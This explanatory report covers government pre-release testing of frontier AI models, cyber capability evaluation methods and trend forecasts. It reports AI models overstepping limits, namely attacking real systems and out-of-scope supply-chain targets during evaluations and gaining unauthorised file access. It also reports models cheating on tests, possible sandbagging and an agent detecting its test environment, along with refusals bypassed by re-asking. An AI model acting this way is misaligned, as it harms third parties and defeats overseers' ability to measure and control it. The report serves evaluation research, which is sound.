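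In early September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. The British government replied that the institute had tested a then-unreleased model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, just the week before. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that withholding one model might be a one-off decision rather than a policy.

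Anthropic's explanation was that nobody outside the United States had the model. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out that Anthropic had also restricted the earlier Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet UK AISI was able to test it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that people in Britain began to fear that only Washington would review frontier models in future.

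On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold their newest models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and had followed this policy with every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

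This request may not explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. The model came out weeks before news of the request, and Anthropic gave a different reason, though some later reports treat the request as the cause. GPT-6 Astra also complicates the official's account, because if the policy applied to every new frontier model, US testers had presumably finished with Astra before UK AISI got it. Politico described a rule about who tests first, but such a rule can still shut the second tester out of pre-release testing if the first takes until launch day.

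The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its position after lobbying by Narayan. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called this the end of a ban, although the original reports described a request. In a speech the next day, Narayan said that UK AISI was now testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he attributed this to several weeks of work with the US government and the developers, including a gathering of AI companies that the King hosted in Scotland.

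Narayan did not list the other models, so it is unclear whether UK AISI ever got Mythos 5.1. By the time he spoke, Google had also given Argon to a group of trusted cyber defenders. "Before release" in Britain can therefore mean before the public gets a model, but after selected companies do. UK AISI's November test of the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that it has regained access to models before release, at least from OpenAI.

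The dispute lasted about six weeks. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a six-week delay in testing would use up between a fifth and a third of the time defenders have to prepare.

UK AISI's access depended on the goodwill of both the companies and the US government. Its agreements are with the companies, but the US government could interrupt them with a request, without passing a law or announcing anything. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteered models "has no teeth", and argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law would help when a developer wants to sell a model in Britain without having it tested. It would have helped less with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic wasn't offering to any British organisation. If Britain ordered an American developer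 to share a model and the US government asked it not to, the developer would probably follow the American request, because its headquarters and many of its largest customers are in the US.

Britain regained its access through diplomacy, and perhaps because its testers are good enough that developers value their work. It could make that access more secure by asking the United States for a written limit on how long the American review may take before UK AISI gets access. The two governments have announced no such commitment. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered whether the US framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

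### Models in use before any release

These arrangements mostly tie government access to a model's release, whether to trusted partners, to the public or on the EU market. The developer may have been using the model for months by then, and a government that tests it only shortly before launch learns nothing from it during that time. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

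Several of the dangers that worry governments don't depend on a model's release. A spy can steal a model as soon as it exists. A developer can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, a process UK AISI warned the Prime Minister about in November. A model can also cause trouble during the developer's own tests. In September 2026 Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Mint lists the site among the systems that models reportedly targeted during testing.

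Executive Order 14409 gives the government a partial route to unreleased models, because a developer can ask for a decision on a model "under development". But the developer chooses when to ask, and the access that follows still depends on the date when partners will get the model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes a little further on reporting. It requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't give the state access to the models.

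Other recent steps are voluntary. NIST, the NSA and CISA have published ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction during training and evaluation, and the recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Under a separate accord with the White House, six companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. These auditors could see problems long before a release, but they will work for the companies, and none of the milestones the White House announced gives government testers access to a model.

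Governments could get access when a developer's staff begin using a model for real work, instead of shortly before its release to customers. In some cases, this would give officials months of extra notice. But testers would have more work, there would be more time for secrets to leak, and some of the models tested would never be released. Developers often keep training a model during internal use, so early results can be out of date by launch, and evaluators would have to test the same model at least twice.

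## How a capability test is run and what it measures

To test a model, evaluators have to turn a general worry, such as that it could help someone break into a hospital, into something they can count. They describe the threat, choose tasks that represent it, find out how people or older models do on those tasks, and set the new model up to do its best. Then they run it several times, score the results and judge what the scores mean outside the test. A mistake at any step can make a dangerous model look harmless, or a harmless one look dangerous. UK AISI's simulated company networks are a good example of this process, partly because the institute has been open about what went wrong with them.

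### From a threat to a task

A test starts from a threat scenario, an account of who might cause harm, what they want and where they would need help. The AI Security Institute calls this work risk modelling, and says it can't translate test results into assessments of risk without it. The prompts and budget should fit the scenario. If officials are worried about inexperienced criminals, the prompts should resemble theirs, and the institute suggests taking them from recordings of inexperienced users. If they are worried about a foreign intelligence service, the model should get expert prompts and a large budget.

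Scenarios are often incomplete, partly because the harm also depends on things outside the model, such as how well hospitals back up their data. The institute has found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence of how it will score in others.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real hospital, so they need a proxy, a safe task that calls for the same skills. The cheapest proxy is a set of written questions, which another AI model marks using experts' marking guides. Questions cover many topics quickly, but a model that can explain how to do something may still be unable to do it. Capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system, are more demanding. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes 95 narrow tasks that UK AISI uses, at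 four levels of difficulty.

Solving a puzzle is very different from attacking a company. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that such puzzles are unrealistic and fairly simple, and that they rarely represent the monitoring an intruder would face. AISI first adapted public puzzles and later built its own cyber ranges, which it describes as simulated networks where experts arrange machines, services and weaknesses so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible.

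More realistic tests take longer. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, with a worrying result at one tier leading to the next. The lightest tier is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The middle tier takes another week or two and adds custom set-up and some work by human experts. The top tier can take several more weeks, with experts attacking the model at length and sometimes trials with volunteers. A government that gets a model for 30 days could complete the first two tiers but would have trouble finishing the third. The system also depends on the quick tests detecting a jump in ability, and the institute lists whether they can do so as an open scientific question.

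### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model finished 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18 steps. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

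The designers of these ranges planted the weaknesses, so they knew a route existed and could count the steps along it. Real company networks have no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the institute therefore built a network with stronger security for Zero Energy and left the models to find their own way through it. The fictional company does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, its network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated machine for administrators' work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual computers automatically. The institute disabled internet access during the tests.

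Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure fault cut short one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

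A range without a planted route makes failure harder to interpret. When a model gets stuck at step 18 of The Last Ones, evaluators know that it has missed something, because the range has a planted route. If every model had failed at Zero Energy, the network might have had no way in that anyone could find. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures there were informative only because another model succeeded, which showed that a way in existed.

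Zero Energy also can't measure much further improvement in success rates, because both Astra models are already at 100%. Evaluators will need a harder range to find out what the next model can do beyond these two.

### What to compare the model with

A score of 3 in 10 could be alarming or trivial, depending on who else could get it. The AI Security Institute compares models either with people or with other leading models. To set a human baseline, evaluators have to decide how skilled the people should be, how long they get, whether they can use the internet and how to reward effort. Paying a few experts to spend 20 hours each on a range is slow and expensive, and an estimate of how long they would take can be wrong.

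Tasks that are hard for people may not be equally hard for models. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, sorted challenges on real software and hardware by difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time on the easy challenges, 15% on the medium ones and 17% on the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, 30% and 39%, so it also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Neither model solved any challenge at the top level, "elite". The pattern could be due to chance if there were few challenges, or the difficulty labels may reflect what people find hard. Either way, officials shouldn't assume that a model that solves some "hard" tasks can do everything an expert can.

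An older model is often a better baseline for noticing change, as GPT-5.6 Sol was for Zero Energy. The comparison is fair only if evaluators put similar effort into getting good performance from both models.

### Bringing out a model's ability

That effort is called elicitation. Evaluators set aside some practice tasks, try the model on them and look at where it goes wrong. They might reword the prompt, change how random the model's output is, or give it better tools. They can also improve the scaffolding, the software around the model that runs its commands, returns the results and helps it recover from errors. If they have enough access and time, they can fine-tune the model too. They keep the changes that help and then run the final set-up on new tasks.

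Evaluators need new tasks because a set-up can fit the practice tasks too closely. If they spend a week adjusting a prompt until the model solves ten particular puzzles, its score on those puzzles will overstate how well it solves others. The AI Security Institute therefore separates practice tasks from test tasks.

Too little elicitation causes the opposite error, and the computing budget alone can make a large difference. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. If the institute had stopped every run at half that amount, at least half of the 12 successes would probably have become failures, and the model would have looked much less capable. In research published in 2026, AISI found that raising the computing budget changes how capable a model appears, how difficult a task it can solve, and even how fast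 frontier models seem to be improving. Evaluators should therefore report the budget with the score.

Testers can't prove that they have found the best set-up. A criminal group that spends six months on one aim may find something that a government team missed in a week. In 2024 the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it was far from being able to claim that it measured the most a model can do. It still described the Zero Energy results as a minimum, since the models' unfamiliar behaviour suggested that they could do more.

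A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Better prompts may not reveal this, so evaluators need other methods to detect it. AISI has compared ten such methods in an exercise in which one team prepared models that might be hiding abilities and another tried to identify which ones were.

### How much ten runs can show

A model's output is partly random, so the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Evaluators repeat the test and use the share of successes to estimate the success rate they would see over thousands of runs. An estimate from ten runs is very rough.

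For a result such as 3 successes in 10, a common method is the Wilson interval. It gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its ends are:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With *p* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, the interval is about 0.356 ± 0.248, so the model's true success rate could have been anywhere from 11% to 60%. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the range would narrow to between 22% and 40%.

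| Model and range | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April), The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (newer version), Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
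| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap a lot. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The newer version may well be better, and its success on Cooling Tower is some evidence of that, but these results don't establish that its success rate doubled.

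A result of zero is especially easy to misread. Suppose a model fails all ten attempts at a task. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. Ten failures therefore rule out rates above about 26% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A model that could break into one network in five would fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time. To rule out rates above 5% with the same confidence, evaluators would need 59 failures in a row.

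The Zero Energy comparison is more convincing than most because the gap between the two models is very unlikely to be due to luck. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only ten attempts, its true rate would probably be below 26%, while the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is probably above 76%.

More runs cost little in computing fees. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168, a hundred runs on Zero Energy would cost about $17,000, much less than five months of engineers' time. It is harder to fit about 1,500 hours of running time into a short testing period. AISI has released a tool that gives more runs to tasks where the estimate is still uncertain and stops early on the others.

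Twelve successes on Zero Energy are good evidence about how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can beat that network, but much weaker evidence about what share of British companies it could break into, because all twelve runs tested the same network. One run on each of a dozen different networks would be more useful to a minister, but the institute would have to build those networks.

### Scoring

The basic score for Zero Energy is easy to produce because a computer can check whether a model has returned the correct scrambled password. Written answers are harder to score. The AI Security Institute uses AI models to mark them and compares those marks with scores from human experts. If the marking guide leaves out a valid answer, or rewards one that sounds right but wouldn't work, the error affects every model that takes the test.

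A pass-or-fail result also doesn't show how close a model came to finishing. Suppose every step of The Last Ones had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attempt. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would finish all 32 steps in only 3% of attempts. At 96.3% it would finish in about 30%, and at 98.4% in about 60%. Real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them, but the arithmetic shows how a small improvement in reliability can make a model seem suddenly dangerous. The average number of steps completed gives evaluators an earlier sign that such a jump may be near. Zero Energy has no planned route, so it has no natural count of steps.

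A test's result also depends on how evaluators combine the runs. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once and averaged a 59% success rate on a set of longer scenarios, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting challenges solved at least once is suitable when an attacker can keep trying without being noticed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. If the first failure would alert the target, the average success rate is the better guide.

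Models can also pass a test without using the skill it is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might, for instance, find the answer in a file that the evaluators forgot to protect. Evaluators look for cheating by reading transcripts, the records of what the model did. Each run uses tens of millions of tokens, and although much of that is the model rereading its own earlier work, there is still too much for evaluators to read in full. AISI has built software to help them decide which parts to check.

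Zero Energy makes cheating harder to define, because the designers wanted the models to find routes that nobody had planned, such as the misconfigured router. A real intruder would have used it too, and real networks are full of such errors. But because of the router, the test did not measure what its designers had intended. It measured what the models can do once they are inside a network, but not how often they could get in from outside. Mathur reports that the next version will test the two starting points separately.

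### From a score to a judgement about danger

The last step relies most on judgement. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the evidence supports the claim that, without its safeguards and given access to internal systems, the model can take control of a small, well-secured network that nobody is watching. An attacker would still have to obtain such a model or get around its safeguards, gain that initial access, and avoid or act faster than any security team. The test did not measure whether an attacker could do any of these things. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said, when the agency issued its public warning, that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

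Some differences between the range and a real company made the range easier to attack, but others may have made it harder. Zero Energy had no security team, but it also had no real users who might fall for a trick and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in most organisations. Haigh thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones. The network also ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services for at least part of their security. It is hard to tell whether that made the range easier or harder to attack.

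The institute can call its results a minimum for the models' abilities, because better tools or a larger budget could only have helped. The results don't establish a minimum for the danger to a typical company, because the range had no defenders and so gives no evidence about how well real ones detect and stop an AI intruder. To get that evidence, the institute could add a working security team to a future range, or compare its results with what professional testers find when hired to attack real companies' networks.

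Evaluators can also decide what a score will mean before they see it. The AI Security Institute's long-term aim is to define in advance which results would put a model above each capability threshold. Otherwise, evaluators may be tempted to explain away an awkward result or to find something alarming in an ordinary one. The institute's forecast for Zero Energy was wrong, but the institute learned something from the error about its own judgement as well as about the models.

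### Trials with human volunteers

The ranges measure what a model can do alone. Many threats involve a person who gets help from a model, and UK AISI did not measure how much the Astra models could help a human attacker. A human uplift trial is designed to measure this kind of help. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other ordinary tools such as internet search, and compare how many people in each group complete a task. This tests the person and model together, including whether people ask useful questions and notice bad advice.

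In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published such a trial, which they ran in a biology laboratory with 153 novices. Among those with AI, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it. These results appear to show that the AI made no difference or did slight harm.

The numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion. The percentages correspond to 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without it, so one more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better, which would mean that AI had doubled the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as they had.

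The low success rates also suggest that the task was too hard for nearly all the volunteers. In such cases, researchers can learn more by recording how far each person got, much as UK AISI counts steps on The Last Ones. Still, if AI had enabled half of the novices to finish, Hong and colleagues would have seen it, so the trial is evidence against the strongest fears about the models it tested.

The other difficulty is that trials are slow. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its results, when published, were already out of date for the newest models. Researchers have to recruit volunteers, arrange laboratory space and wait for people to finish, and more computing power doesn't speed this up. A trial therefore rarely fits into the days or weeks before a release. Its main use for early warning is to calibrate faster tests. If a trial finds that volunteers start to benefit from models with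 a certain score on an automated test, evaluators can watch for the next model that reaches that score.

### Testing what a model tends to do

Ranges and uplift trials measure a model's ability. In September 2026 UK AISI published a different kind of test, which checks whether a model will do something harmful that nobody asked for. It followed several incidents in which models told only to complete a cyber evaluation went on to attack real systems outside it. One of these was the institute's own incident in July.

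To avoid a repeat, the institute used a tool called Petri, in which other AI models simulate the entire environment. The tested model issues commands and receives made-up but plausible replies, so its actions don't affect any real system. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that evaluators gave the unreleased model an ordinary cyber evaluation and watched whether it stayed within bounds. They switched off the filters that normally block such activity to see what the model would attempt without them.

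In UK AISI simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on.

To measure ability, evaluators try to elicit the best performance a model can give. But in this kind of test, if they pushed the model towards an attack, they would learn only that it follows instructions. The prompts should instead be as close as possible to the ones people use in ordinary work, and the model should have a reasonable alternative to misbehaving.

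The 29.2% rate therefore applies to the situations the institute chose. These resemble the earlier incidents, in which a model was trying to complete a difficult hacking task. The rate could be close to zero when the same model is helping someone write a letter. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more useful than the figure itself, though a more capable model may complete more attacks simply because it is better at carrying them out. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help show whether a model attempts more attacks or succeeds at more of those it attempts.

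The simulation may also be unconvincing. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or might take more risks because nothing is real. Models can work out a good deal about where they are. In April 2026 AISI described an AI agent that identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test environment, despite measures to prevent it. The incidents on real systems are some evidence that the simulated behaviour isn't just an effect of the simulation, but they can't confirm the rate measured there.

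Small samples are a particular problem for tests of what a model is inclined to do, because a rare behaviour can still be serious in a model that millions of people use. To be 95% confident that a model acts outside its permitted limits in fewer than one in a thousand sessions, evaluators would need about 3,000 runs with no violations, and those runs would have to resemble the way people will use the model.

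## From test results to a forecast

A capability test shows officials what one model could do when they tested it. To prepare for the next model, they also need to know how fast results are changing. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025, and found it only modestly better at hacking than an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.1. That result alone gave officials little reason to hurry. Eight months later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

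Evaluators can see such a change coming only if they have a series of results on a scale that outlasts any single test. Percentage scores work poorly because they stop at 100%, and evaluators then have to move to harder tasks, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones.

### The time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about 50 minutes, though the model itself may work much faster.

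To estimate a horizon, evaluators run the model several times on each task (around eight times in METR's case, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*). They then fit a logistic curve, which describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

*P*(*L*) = 1 / (1 + (*L*/*H*50)^*β*)

Here *L* is the time the task takes a human, *H*50 is the 50% horizon, and *β* describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *L* equals *H*50, the chance of success is one half. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of *H*50 × 0.25^(1/*β*). If *β* is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours has an 80% horizon of one hour.

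UK AISI applies the method to hacking in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. The tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. This figure applies only to similar tasks.

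### Extrapolating the trend

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a threshold is:

*t* = *D* × log2(*H*\*/*H*0)

*D* is the doubling time, *H*0 is the present horizon, and *H*\* is the threshold. If the horizon is one hour and officials want to be ready when it reaches eight hours, the horizon must double three times, so the wait is three times *D*.

In November 2025, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks, which it published that December in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. At that rate, the wait would be 24 months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, which cuts the wait to 14 months. The newer estimate counts from late 2024, when developers began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. A department that started a two-year programme in November would have found out three months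 later that it had much less time than it thought.

An error in the doubling time, *D*, is usually worse than an error in the threshold. If the dangerous level turns out to be 16 hours instead of eight, the date moves later by one doubling time, but an error in *D* changes the whole wait by the same proportion. UK AISI checked how much its February estimate depended on any one model by leaving each out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which gives a wait of 12 to 15 months in the example.

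That range is narrow, but it covers only the influence of single models that the institute had already tested. Two models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

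The institute doesn't appear to have published a new headline doubling time since. When Burnham spoke to Parliament's Liaison Committee on 30 November, the figures behind his remarks were still eight months and then under five, though he added that the strongest models since February were improving faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Zero Energy can't provide a new doubling time, because it is a single network that a model either beats or doesn't, so it doesn't show how success changes with task length. After that test, the institute wrote that there was "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. That is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence that the acceleration will continue.

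Public accounts of the estimate also left out some of its conditions. In April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter from two ministers, warned business leaders that the threat was changing. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported the accompanying figure as frontier capabilities doubling every four months, down from eight. The doubling UK AISI measured was in the length of narrow hacking tasks that models finish under a fixed budget. A model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and the estimate doesn't apply to biology or persuasion.

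### METR's series

METR's measurements of software tasks are the main independent comparison. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and re-estimated 14 models. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, the same as with the old tasks. The doubling time is 131 days when counted from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Poleg's *Old/New* uses a METR results file that runs to April 2026 and gives similar figures of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

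UK AISI fitted its own trend to METR's results, using the 80% horizon and models since late 2024, and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. A third group, the research firm Lyptus, applied METR's method to 291 hacking tasks with help from ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024.

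| Series | Models counted from | Doubling time | Wait for a rise from 1 to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus, hacking | 2019 | 9.8 months | 29 months |
| UK AISI, hacking (November 2025) | not stated here | 8 months | 24 months |
| METR, software | 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Lyptus, hacking | 2024 | 5.7 months | 17 months |
| UK AISI, hacking (February 2026) | late 2024 | 4.7 months | 14 months |
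| METR, software | 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| METR, software | 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |

The start date changes the forecast at least as much as the choice of evaluator does. A long series averages today's progress with slower progress from earlier years, while a short one relies on few models. A forecaster who picks the start date after looking at the chart can also make the acceleration seem greater than it is. Late 2024 is easier to justify than most start dates, because reasoning models changed how developers built their systems. Even so, officials should ask to see the forecast with more than one start date.

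The individual horizons are uncertain too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data file as accessed in October 2026, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. The top of that interval is nearly four times the bottom, or almost two doublings, which is about eight months of progress at 4.2 months per doubling. Because the interval includes eight hours, METR's data can't show whether the model was above or below an eight-hour threshold.

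Statistical choices matter more as the tasks become too easy for the models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in how the organisation fitted its curves. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so it would delay a forecast date by only about six weeks.

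A missing upper limit is more serious. To find a 50% horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR is running out of them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an early version of Mythos Preview a horizon of "at least 16 hours" in May 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. UK AISI has the same problem because its longest task takes an expert 12 hours. Both organisations' measurements therefore became unclear at about the time officials most needed to know whether the trend had changed.

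### Closed models as a preview of open-weight ones

Officials can also forecast when an ability that a closed model already has will appear in an open-weight model, which anyone can download. UK AISI estimates the lag between closed and open-weight models by finding the closed model that performs most like a given open-weight one and counting the months between their release dates.

The estimate of four to seven months comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2, from June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 narrow hacking tasks. On the simulated networks it only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not itself at the frontier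 of hacking. The range therefore describes the best open-weight model better than open-weight models in general. The best one matters most to defenders, because attackers can choose which model to download. Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months.

Adding the lag to a closed model's release date gives a rough forecast. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, the window would be March to June. These dates are compatible with Haigh's expectation that such abilities will appear in open-weight models during 2027. But AISI warned that its lag doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and the Astra models came after those.

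The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays constant. If closed models double their horizon every 4.7 months, an open-weight model seven months behind has about a third of the frontier horizon. If they double it every three months, an open-weight model with the same lag has about a fifth.

When the ability arrives, it may be much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at advertised prices and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attack that was too expensive to try on thousands of small companies might then become affordable. The open-weight models' safeguards made little difference. V4-Pro refused some tasks, but the evaluators got past this by asking again a few times.

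The two governments had a chance to use this approach on Kimi K3 before its open release. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

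On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. The evaluators also used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web code. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks.

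The apparent lag depends on which result one uses. The first closed model finished The Last Ones in April and Kimi K3 did so in July, which suggests a lag of about three months. But a single success in ten attempts is weak evidence, with a 95% Wilson interval from 2% to 40%. Kimi K3 also completed fewer steps on average than the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April, which averaged 22. That fits a lag of more than three months. Kimi K3 hadn't begun to catch up on the most serious ExploitBench outcome.

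The joint assessment also places models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. A model that solves half of a set of tasks would solve about 91% of them after such a gain. Unlike a time horizon, this scale doesn't require timing human experts, and it can combine several tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports rising trends on this scale since early 2025 for both American and Chinese models. Kimi K3's position is less certain than the others because it is based only on ExploitBench. The way the model was hosted limited which tests the evaluators could run.

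### How the budget and success rate change the forecast

A fixed token budget makes results comparable from year to year, but it also hides part of the trend. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from summer 2026, estimated that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task a person could finish in a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week of work. A limit of 2.5 million tokens therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. It understates the abilities of newer models the most, because they make better use of a larger budget.

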